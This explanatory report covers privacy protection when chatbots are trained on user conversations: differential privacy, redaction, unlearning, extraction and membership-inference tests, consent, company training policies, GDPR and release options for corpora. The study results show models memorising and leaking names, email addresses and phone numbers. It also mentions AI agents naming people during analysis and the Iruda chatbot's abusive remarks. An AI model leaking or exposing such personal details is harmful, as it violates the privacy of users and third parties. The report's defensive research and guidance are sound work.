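Clipping limits how far any single example can move the model, and the noise hides the small push that remains. The model still learns "Yours faithfully" because thousands of letters end with it and push the model in a similar direction. Only one letter pushes it towards "Lund" after "my former manager, Peter", and the noise can hide that push. An accounting program calculates ε by adding up the privacy loss over all the steps.

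### Protecting a message or a person

A value of ε means little unless the developer says what counts as one record. In *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024) point out that most research protects single pieces of text, so people who contribute more pieces get weaker protection.

By the simplest rule, a person with k records has a limit of k × ε, so a limit of 0.5 per message becomes 25 for someone with 50 messages. The allowance, δ, grows even faster, because it is multiplied by (e^(kε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1), which is about 100 billion in this example. A δ of one in ten billion would become larger than 1, and since no probability exceeds 1, the guarantee would give no protection. More exact calculations for DP-SGD give lower figures, but heavy users still get weaker protection than people who sent one message.

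Developers can fix this by treating all of one person's messages as a single record. They can cap the number of messages per person and add enough noise to hide the combined effect of those messages. Alternatively, they can draw a batch of people instead of messages, average the gradients of each person's messages, and clip that average. Both methods set the same limit on each person's influence on the model, whether that person wrote five messages or 5,000.

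Chua and colleagues tested both methods on the Enron emails, where half the senders had written no more than two emails and one had written 5,049. They measured the perplexity of a small GPT-2 model on new emails (lower is better). Perplexity was 19.5 without privacy protection, using at most ten emails per sender, and 28.5 with the cap and ε = 8 per sender. At ε = 1, it was 35.2 with the cap and about 34 with averaging. On book summaries, perplexity rose much less, from 25.6 without privacy protection to 27.0 at ε = 8.

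The researchers mention that chatbot users might need this protection, but they did not test it on dialogue. Szep's team could not test it either, because their records did not show which documents concerned the same patient. Public research has therefore not yet shown how well user-level protection works for chatbot training.

Even user-level protection covers only the person who wrote the messages. Peter Lund may appear in Marta's chats and in those of several other former employees. Lukas and colleagues note that differential privacy limits what a model reveals about who contributed a text, but does not account for whom the text is about. If several users discuss the same person's illness, the model can learn about it from their messages together.

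### Redaction compared with differential privacy

Redaction before training, by contrast, can remove Lund's name from everyone's messages, but it does not hide whose messages the developer used. Lukas's team compared redaction with differentially private training on the court cases, using the large GPT-2 and ε = 8 per record.

| Test | No protection | Differential privacy | Redaction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
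| Personal details extracted | 23% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Right name chosen from 100 candidates | 70% | 8% | 1% | 1% |
| Membership inference (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 0.96 | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.5 |
| Perplexity on new text | 9 | 14 | 16 | 16 |

Redaction stopped the extraction of names, but membership inference remained fairly accurate. With differential privacy, membership inference no longer worked, though some names could still be extracted.

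The zeros for redaction probably understate leakage, because the researchers used the same software to remove personal details and to recognise leaked ones. A name that the software missed in the training text would probably not have counted as a leak. The 3% is also the most favourable figure in relative terms. On the healthcare reviews, differential privacy only about halved extraction from the same model, from 13.6% to 6.5%.

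Redaction also needs to happen before training. Wang and Asokan fine-tuned a diffusion model on unredacted Enron messages, then gave it copies with only the email addresses blanked out. The model filled in 40.5% of the addresses correctly, compared with 1.4% before fine-tuning. Furukawa and Oprea found a similar but smaller effect in ordinary models.

### What private training costs

Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (*VaultGemma*, 2025) trained a one-billion-parameter Google model with differential privacy from the start. They argue that using differential privacy only during fine-tuning can give a false sense of security, because the model may already have memorised personal details from its pretraining text. The same risk applies to conversations, since published corpora and shared chats can end up in that text.

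VaultGemma's privacy guarantee is ε ≤ 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. The training data could include up to seven copies of a document, and the guarantee treats each copy as a separate record. By the simple rule of multiplying ε by the number of copies, a text that fits in one sequence but appears seven times would have a limit of 14. The limit would be higher for a person whose details appear in many documents.

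The researchers gave the model the beginnings of about a million training passages, and it never reproduced the next 50 tokens, even approximately. Every earlier Gemma model trained without differential privacy had memorised a measurable share. The table shows scores on three standard tests.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3, same size, ordinary training | GPT-2, from 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy school science | 52% | 71% | 51% |
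| Choosing a plausible continuation | 39% | 61% | 48% |
| Trivia questions | 11% | 40% | 6% |

Sinha and colleagues conclude that private training now produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from roughly five years earlier. Some of the gap comes instead from VaultGemma's design and training recipe, which were older than Gemma 3's.

Private training also needs very large batches. VaultGemma's had about 518,000 sequences each, processed on 2,048 of Google's AI chips. At each step, the noise had a typical size of 0.61 × C per weight, which across a billion weights gives a total length of about 0.61 × √1,000,000,000 × C, or 19,400 × C. The clipped gradients of 1,000 sequences could total at most 1,000 × C, far less than the noise, while those of 518,000 sequences can total up to 27 times the length of the noise. A small team cannot train at this scale, although fine-tuning methods that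 change far fewer weights need less noise in total.

The low trivia score suggests a loss of factual accuracy that standard training metrics can miss. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, fine-tuned a six-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles and had it write articles on given subjects. On AI topics that were new to the model, 38% of its claims were correct after ordinary training, 34% with ε = 16 and 32% with ε = 8. The model scored 33% before fine-tuning, so at ε = 8 it had apparently learned none of the new facts.

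A private model is meant not to learn rare facts, since they look just like personal details. But the models in this study often wrote something false instead of leaving the fact out. On the science articles, they were less accurate than the ordinary model but often had better perplexity, so developers who check only perplexity would miss the problem. Ramesh and colleagues found that a fact had to recur several times before a private model learned it.

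Fine-tuning on conversations may suffer less than this, because its main purpose is usually to teach a style or task. In the tests by Szep's team, differential privacy at ε = 6 lowered the score for writing follow-up plans only from 0.72 to 0.70 when the model was trained on more than 26,000 documents. On the much smaller set of pathology reports, it lowered the score from 0.86 to 0.55.

Developers can also apply differential privacy to a model that generates artificial conversations and train the chatbot on those conversations. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a guide written mostly by Google researchers, recommends protecting whole users or larger groups where possible, limiting how much each user contributes, and testing the output for leaks before anyone uses it. If the generator has a differential privacy guarantee, training any number of chatbots on its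 output does not weaken that guarantee. The guide warns that artificial data is not private by itself, because a generator without differential privacy can copy real records.

### Fixing a model after training

Szep's team compared private training with remedies applied to an already fine-tuned model. One was UnDial, an unlearning method that lowers the probabilities the model assigns to chosen names. Another was preference training, which teaches the model to prefer text with the names masked over the same text with them visible. The table shows results for the discharge summaries. The task score measures how closely the follow-up plans resemble the real ones, and the names are those from the dataset that the model produced at any point in the test.

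| Method | Task score, 1 billion parameters | Different names | Task score, 8 billion parameters | Different names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.52 | 719 | 0.40 | 1,002 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.72 | 1,081 | 0.74 | 310 |
| Differential privacy, ε = 6 | 0.70 | 273 | 0.72 | 558 |
| Unlearning | 0.70 | 1,161 | 0.64 | 861 |
| Preference training | 0.72 | 1,007 | 0.70 | 18 |

Differential privacy did best on the small model, and preference training did best on the large one. The small fine-tuned model's results are averages of three or five runs, but the large model's results come from one run per method. Given how much the small model's results varied between runs, the ranking for the large model could change if someone repeated the test.

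Preference training may stop a model from writing names without removing what it has stored. With the small model, the same change in query wording produced over 17,000 names from both the ordinary version and the preference-trained one. Many of these names were guesses, because the original model gave a similar result, but the training had clearly not taught the model to withhold names in general. The researchers also tried penalising name predictions during fine-tuning, but on the discharge summaries the number of names completed correctly rose from one to 17.

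In the unlearning test, the researchers deliberately tried UnDial on names other than those it targeted. Suppressing some names did not make the small model safer for everyone else, but this result does not show whether UnDial removes the names it targets.

Further training for another purpose does not reliably prevent leaks either. Wang and Asokan took a diffusion model that had memorised Enron messages and trained it to follow instructions, a common last step before release. It then revealed fewer email addresses, but in three of four tests it revealed as many phone numbers as before, or slightly more. They suggest that instruction training partly overwrites email addresses, because they resemble ordinary language, but not strings of digits. They tried this on only one model and did not try preference training.

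### When removing one person's data exposes another's

The most reliable form of unlearning is to retrain the model without the data. The study of ripple effects tested how this affects the people whose data remains. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on text that contained email addresses, ran 25,000 queries, removed every address the model revealed from the text and trained a new model on the rest. Given the same queries, the new model revealed addresses that the first had not. They repeated the removal and retraining until no more addresses appeared, which took four rounds.

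Randomness in retraining could have explained the new addresses, so the researchers also trained five new models without removing anything. The models with deletions revealed more new addresses in every comparison. Removing a random tenth of the addresses, which is closer to what happens when users ask a company to delete their data, had a similar effect.

The newly exposed addresses had been nearly as predictable to the first model as the ones it revealed. The researchers think these addresses were already close to being memorised, and that removing the first group exposed them. If so, a few rounds of removal would eliminate most of the addresses that a given set of queries can extract, though other queries might still find more.

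Adding some people's data to the training set can also expose other people's. When the number of addresses in the training data doubled, the number extracted rose from 57 to 283. The first tenth of the addresses, which were in every version of the data, leaked up to 7.5 times as often once all the others were added.

Later training can also make details from earlier training extractable. The researchers could not extract some email addresses soon after the model had trained on them, but could after it trained on other text with similar names. When they removed that text and repeated the later stage, 167 of 177 such addresses could no longer be extracted. Marta Ellison's email address could therefore surface because the developer later added chats from other people called Marta.

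The study tested only email addresses and models with up to eight billion parameters, so the size of these effects in a large chatbot is unknown. The effects are still a good reason for developers to repeat their extraction tests after every deletion and every new stage of training, and to check each time for data from all earlier stages.

### Measures for a small team

A team that fine-tunes a model on a few thousand conversations could take these steps in order:

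1. Redact both sides of every conversation before training, and check a sample by hand. Lukas's results support this strongly for names that the software can recognise, but not for jobs, employers and other details that it leaves in.
2. Remove duplicates, and avoid splitting a dialogue into overlapping examples. The evidence is good for details that the model learns to produce, and weaker for details that appear only in users' messages.
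3. Train only on the replies, with few passes and the smallest adequate model. The evidence for this is mostly indirect, but these choices also save money.
4. Run the same extraction tests on the original model and the fine-tuned one. The hospital experiments show how easily guesses can pass for memorised names.
5. Consider differential privacy only if there is plenty of data. Lukas's team could not train a model that was both useful and reasonably private on 1,268 court cases, and the pathology results point the same way.

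### Measures for a large developer

A company with conversations from millions of users can do more:

1. Redact and remove duplicates across all users, and cap the number of conversations that each person contributes. The cap limits repetition and makes user-level protection affordable.
2. Fine-tune with differential privacy for each user, or use it to generate artificial conversations. The guarantee is a mathematical proof, so it holds even against attacks that nobody has invented yet. The cost for a large chatbot is uncertain, because the published user-level tests used small models and other kinds of text.
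3. Add preference training against revealing personal details. One run on an eight-billion-parameter model gave very good results, but the small model's answers to reworded queries show that this should not be the only protection.
4. Test for leaks after every later training stage. The experiments on diffusion models and ripple effects both support this.
5. Collect deletion requests into batches, retrain from a version of the model that never had the users' data, and test again for other people's details. Retraining is expensive, but it is the only form of unlearning described here that is certain to remove the influence of the deleted records.

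## Consent, legal duties and the decision to release

A developer who redacts carefully and limits memorisation still needs people's consent, or some other legal ground, before using their conversations. Researchers usually ask for consent on a form, while the large chatbot companies rely mostly on default settings and privacy policies that people rarely read. Mistakes at this stage are hard to repair, because nobody can recall every copy of a published corpus or easily remove one person's text from a trained model.

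### What consent has to cover

Suppose a research team asks Marta Ellison to donate the conversation that contains her cover letter. If the consent form reads only "I agree to the use of my data for research", she has to guess which uses that covers. She might accept a researcher reading the letter but not her employer finding it online, and she might not think of model training at all.

| Use | What she needs to know first | What withdrawal can still do |
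|---|---|---|
| People read the text | Who they are, who employs them, and whether they see whole conversations | Stop further reading |
| A developer trains a model on it | Whether outsiders will be able to query or download the model | Keep it out of later training, but not out of finished models |
| Researchers publish the original text | That anyone can copy it, and that her job and town may identify her without her name | Remove it from the team's own site, but not from other people's computers |

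Companies' terms for users have the same limits. According to Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*, turning training off keeps a user's old and new chats out of future training, but her old chats stay in models Anthropic has already trained and in training it has already started.

OpenAI deletes chats within 30 days of a user clearing them, unless it must keep them for security or legal reasons or has already de-identified them and disconnected them from the user's account. If OpenAI has already cut the link between Marta's letter and her account, it may be unable to find the letter when she asks for its deletion, yet a colleague could still recognise her from the text.

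Marta also cannot consent for Peter Lund. Company rules sometimes let one person share another's words for training. Meta stated in *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025) that it does not train on private messages, but clarified in March 2026 that it may if anyone in the chat shares them with its AI features. A research team can be stricter and remove other people's details even when the donor has agreed to publish her own.

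A good consent form would ask for a separate answer on each use and give the planned publication date, since withdrawal is fully effective only until then. It would also avoid mixed messages. In the Anthropic Interviewer release, some people who had consented to publication were also told that nothing would be attributed to them personally. According to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, the company added a description in July 2026 of the data it collects from people who join its studies and interviews.

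### Training defaults at the chatbot companies

In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues at Stanford (2025) compared 28 policies, help pages and notices from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They read most of these documents as they stood in May 2025 and judged them mainly against California's consumer privacy law. They concluded that all six companies appear to train on users' chats by default.

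The evidence is weakest for Amazon, whose written policies did not mention AI training. The researchers relied on a notice in its Nova chatbot, and their table lists Amazon's default as "not specified". They also concluded that four of the companies appear to train on children's chats. Google did so only if a teenager opted in. For Amazon, Meta and OpenAI, the researchers inferred this from the lack of a stated exception.

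The next table gives the companies' more recent terms for personal accounts, except for Amazon.

| Company | Does it train on chats? | What switching training off covers | How long it keeps chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, unless the user opts out | New conversations | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days, with exceptions |
| Anthropic | If the user's setting allows it | New chats, and stored chats in future training | Five years with training on, 30 days with it off |
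| Google | While Keep Activity is on | Future chats | 18 months by default, or up to three years if a person has reviewed them |
| Microsoft, older Copilot app | Yes, unless the user opts out or is in an excluded group | Future conversations | 18 months by default |
| Meta | Yes | No general opt-out | As long as Meta considers necessary |

The OpenAI entry comes partly from the company's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated in March 2026. The table covers the Copilot app that Microsoft replaced in August 2026. Its excluded groups are signed-in users under 18, people who are not signed in, some business and Microsoft 365 users, and everyone in Brazil, mainland China, Israel, Nigeria, South Korea and Vietnam. PolitiFact found in November 2025 that users of Meta's chatbot cannot opt out. Meta acknowledges that its training data may include names and other details from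 people's interactions with its AI.

Until it changed its terms in 2025, Anthropic trained on the chats of users who had explicitly agreed. Its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) presented the new terms as giving users a choice, which they had to make by 8 October to keep using Claude. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, described the change as a move from opt-in to opt-out, because Anthropic may now train on chats unless the user disables the setting. Requiring everyone to choose is better than a silent default, but many people will probably leave the setting as they find it.

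Opting out of training does not necessarily stop people from reading chats. Google's reviewers may still read them for safety reasons when Keep Activity is off. OpenAI allows access to chats for abuse investigations, support and legal matters. Microsoft offered no opt-out from human review in the older Copilot app.

Users can also share more than they intend when they give feedback. If someone with Keep Activity off sends feedback about Gemini, Google also collects up to 24 hours of that person's chats and may keep them for three years. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, giving one of Claude's answers a thumbs-up or thumbs-down lets the company store the whole conversation for up to five years and possibly train on it. If Marta rated her German translation, she would also be submitting the letter.

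Business customers get more protection. OpenAI, for example, does not train on their data unless they opt in. King and colleagues criticise this as a two-tier system, in which ordinary users must find a setting to get the protection that paying organisations receive automatically.

Policies describe what companies allow themselves to do, which may differ from what they actually do. OpenAI and Anthropic both say they reduce or filter personal information before training, but give few details. In ABC News' *AI chatbots and privacy* (2026), King noted that outsiders still don't know what data the companies remove or how they clean the rest.

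### What European law requires

The GDPR covers far more of a conversation than most redaction tools search for, including details such as Marta's years in her job. It still covers these details when they are stored in another form. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, explains in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that information can relate to a person even when only a machine can read it.

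An organisation needs a legal basis for each use of personal data. Consent is one. Another is "legitimate interests", which Google relies on when it uses Europeans' Gemini chats to improve and develop its models. The EDPB sets out three steps for this second basis:

1. The organisation must have a lawful, clearly described and real interest. Developing a chatbot that assists users can qualify.
2. It must need the data for that interest. If a less intrusive method would work, it should use that instead.
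3. People's own interests and rights must not outweigh the organisation's. This depends partly on what they could reasonably expect when they typed the text.

The second step makes redaction legally relevant. If a model learns just as well from letters with invented names, a company will struggle to show that it needed the real ones.

Data about political opinions and health belong to the GDPR's special categories. To use such data, an organisation needs both a legal basis and an exception from a short list, which includes explicit consent but not legitimate interests. Marta could give explicit consent for the mention of the Green Party, but only her father could give it for the mention of his stroke.

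Another exception covers facts that people have clearly made public themselves. The EDPB warns that public access alone is not enough, so someone who collects shared chats from search results cannot assume the writers meant to make their illnesses public.

Organisations must also tell people how they will use their data. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *EDPS v SRB* that this duty applies from the time of collection, whether or not the recipient could identify anyone. Constantin applied the ruling to Project Lily, arguing that OpenAI had to inform users even if no contractor could work out who wrote a chat. This is a journalist's reading of a case about other parties, but it follows the court's reasoning closely. Constantin also notes that Italy's regulator had already fined OpenAI €15 million, including €9 million for processing data without an adequate legal basis.

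### When a model counts as anonymous

If a trained model is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to the model itself. The Irish regulator asked the EDPB whether this is true of every model trained on personal data. The board answered that it is not, and that regulators must judge each model separately. For a model to count as anonymous, two probabilities must be "insignificant" for each person in the training data:

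- that someone could extract the person's data directly from the model;
- that someone could obtain the data by querying it, deliberately or by accident.

Regulators must consider every method that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to extract personal information from a model. They should take into account the cost and time involved, current technology, and any other information an attacker may have. They should also consider attackers with direct access to the model, so a filter on a chatbot's answers is not enough by itself.

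This standard will be hard for models trained on chats to meet. An extraction test that recovers nothing about 1,000 randomly chosen people could still miss a leak rate of 0.3%, and the EDPB's standard applies to each person rather than to the average. The opinion sets no numerical limit for "insignificant", so two regulators could reach different conclusions from the same test.

Whether a model still contains personal data also matters to companies that use somebody else's model. If it does, and the developer trained it unlawfully, a company that deploys it should have checked where the data came from and whether a regulator or court had found a violation. If the developer has since made the model truly anonymous, the earlier violation should not affect its later use.

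Meta had postponed training on Europeans' public posts while regulators clarified the law. In April 2025 it announced that it would start, and would also use people's conversations with its AI. It claimed the EDPB's opinion had "affirmed" that its original approach met its legal obligations. This is a generous reading, because the opinion gives general criteria and leaves individual cases to national regulators. People in the EU can object through a form, although Meta's summary mentions objections only to the use of public data.

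### The chatbot trained on private messages

South Korea's privacy regulator had already punished a company for training a chatbot on private messages. Scatter Lab, a start-up in Seoul, ran Iruda, a chatbot with the persona of a young woman. In January 2021 users complained that it made racist, homophobic and ableist remarks, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*. The regulator then investigated where Iruda's training data had come from.

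The data were messages from KakaoTalk, a popular Korean messaging service. Scatter Lab had collected them through two earlier apps, Science of Love and Text At, Verdict reported. The regulator found that the company had used 9.4 billion messages from about 600,000 app users without their consent and outside the stated purpose (Lee, 2021, *South Korean AI chatbot developer fined for illegally collecting personal data*). That averages more than 15,000 messages per user.

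On 28 April 2021, about 100 days after the investigation began, the regulator found eight violations and ordered Scatter Lab to pay 103.3 million won (then about $93,000), or about 15 US cents per user. The total consisted of a 55.5 million won surcharge and a 47.8 million won fine. According to Jo's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'*, it was the first such sanction against an AI company.

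The case depended as much on what the messages were used for as on whether they were kept secret. Users had given the apps their messages for a different service. Each chat also had at least one other participant, who may never have used either app. Verdict also mentions an upload to the code-sharing site GitHub, and a fine cannot recover any copies that strangers made there.

### Chats that reach new hands without a research release

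Chats can also reach new readers without anyone deciding to publish a corpus. In 2025 search engines listed ChatGPT conversations that users had shared by link. OpenAI removed the feature that allowed this after public criticism. King and colleagues cite the listing as an example of data moving beyond the purpose people supplied it for. They also found that Amazon let search engines list shared Nova chats, although it removed the user's name. That would have done little to protect Marta, because her name was also in the letter she signed.

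If a chatbot company collapses, its stored conversations might be among the assets that a buyer wants, so another company could end up holding people's chats.

A sale could leave out children's conversations, but only if the company knew which of its users were children.

Anyone who holds a corpus can plan for a change of ownership by promising to delete the data, or ask for consent again, before the new owner takes over. Research groups have the same problem on a smaller scale when the person who promised to look after the data changes jobs.

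### Forms of release

A research team that wants others to benefit from its corpus has several options besides putting everything online.

| Form | Who can read the real conversations | What outsiders can do | Can the team still remove a conversation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open download | Anyone | Check results, ask new questions, train models | Only from its own copy |
| Download with terms | Anyone who accepts the terms | The same, within the terms | Only from its own copy, though it can ask known users to delete theirs |
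| Vetted access | Approved researchers | Check results and ask approved questions | Yes, if the text stays on the team's system |
| Summaries only | The team | Use the published totals | Yes, but the totals remain |
| Synthetic conversations | The team | Test software and study broad patterns | Yes, but artificial copies already released remain |

Terms of use, such as PRISM's ban on identifying participants, give honest researchers a clear rule and the team releasing the data grounds for complaint. But they don't prevent violations, and the team will rarely find out about them. A careful researcher could also break the terms by accident, since AI agents sometimes name people during ordinary analysis.

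*When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (Wang, Bilal and Zaman, 2026) is an example of vetted access. The researchers studied when chatbot answers about money and health confuse people, using conversations from 2,626 American users who had chosen to share their histories with a data company for payment. They received de-identified text, allowed only authorised team members to access it on secure systems, and published only combined results. These restrictions suit conversations about money and health well, but readers without access cannot check how the team classified the conversations.

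Summaries can reveal personal information when groups are small. If a table shows that one participant from Aldermere discussed a stroke, her neighbours learn almost as much from it as they would from the conversation. Teams can merge small groups or leave them out.

Synthetic conversations reveal less personal information than redacted ones, but Xin and colleagues found that they can misrepresent what real users talk about. They are therefore better suited to testing software than to measuring how often people ask about their health.

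### How PIPPA separated training from publication

PIPPA is a public corpus of nearly 26,000 role-play conversations from Character.AI, a service on which people talk to AI characters. Members of an online community used a small browser program to copy their own chats, then sent them to a project building role-play models called Pygmalion. Contributors could opt out of the public release and still let the project train its models on their chats (Gosling and Dale 2023, *PIPPA*).

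This is better than a single yes or no, but the paper leaves unclear whether users had to actively agree to publication. Gosling and Dale describe an opt-out, under which silence counts as agreement, yet also state that the public part contains only conversations whose users explicitly permitted publication. They searched for personal details and redacted what they found, but acknowledge that some may remain.

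Even if contributors opted out of publication, their chats could still leak through the Pygmalion models. Anyone can download these models, and a model trained on the withheld chats could have memorised parts of them. Contributors also may not have remembered everything they were submitting. The median conversation in the public corpus has 10 turns, but the longest has 11,491, and few people would reread a conversation that long before deciding whether to share it.

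### The case for open data and the case against

Without public corpora, outside researchers would depend on companies' accounts of how people use their chatbots. Gosling and Dale add that a large set of conversations is especially important for fine-tuning small models, which are cheaper and easier to run. Good dialogue data was scarce when they began collecting conversations in December 2022.

Open data also lets others check a result. *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (Tannenbaum, 2026) measured how much of a user's request appears in the last message of a conversation. In 670 conversations from a private commercial corpus, the last message typically contained 35.6% of the distinct content words the user had written. In 7,463 conversations from the open PRISM dataset, the figure was 36.4%. Outsiders can repeat only the PRISM measurement, because the other corpus is private. PRISM's makers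 had collected the conversations for a different purpose, so reusing them required no new participants.

The first argument against releasing a corpus openly is that the people in the text cannot foresee how much better re-identification will become, and third parties such as Peter Lund never had a choice about being included. A problem discovered after open release also affects an unknown number of copies, whereas a closed corpus has a known group of readers.

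Some of the benefits do not require publication. Tannenbaum's measurements used word counts and simple search patterns, so a team with a closed corpus could run another researcher's program and return only the totals. This would work less well for questions that require reading the conversations, such as whether a chatbot gave someone good advice. The team would also have to be willing to help its critics.

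The argument for openness is therefore strongest for conversations that people wrote for a study after agreeing to publication. It is weaker for donated chat histories and weakest for company logs, whose writers may have agreed only to a default setting.

### Choosing a form of release

The consent form limits what a research team can release. If participants agreed only to use by the team, the team should ask them again before publishing their text, however well the redaction worked. If participants have consented to publication, the team can weigh what other researchers need against the results of its re-identification test.

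Open download is reasonable for conversations about exam questions, because people had little reason to mention their personal lives in them. Vetted access suits full chat histories, because a reader could combine details from hundreds of one person's conversations. A company that wants to share findings from its logs should probably publish summaries, or synthetic conversations generated with differential privacy for each user.

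A team can also divide a corpus, for example by publishing the conversations without user ID numbers or survey answers and keeping the linked version for approved researchers. If it publishes only the conversations of people who agreed, it should compare them with the rest. People who refuse may have more sensitive chats, and if so, the public part will underrepresent health problems and political opinions.

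If the choice is close, the team should start with the more restricted form of release, because it can widen access later, after a better test or a new round of consent, but cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. It should also set a date to review the decision. Otherwise, a temporary restriction may stay in place after everyone has forgotten the reason for it.
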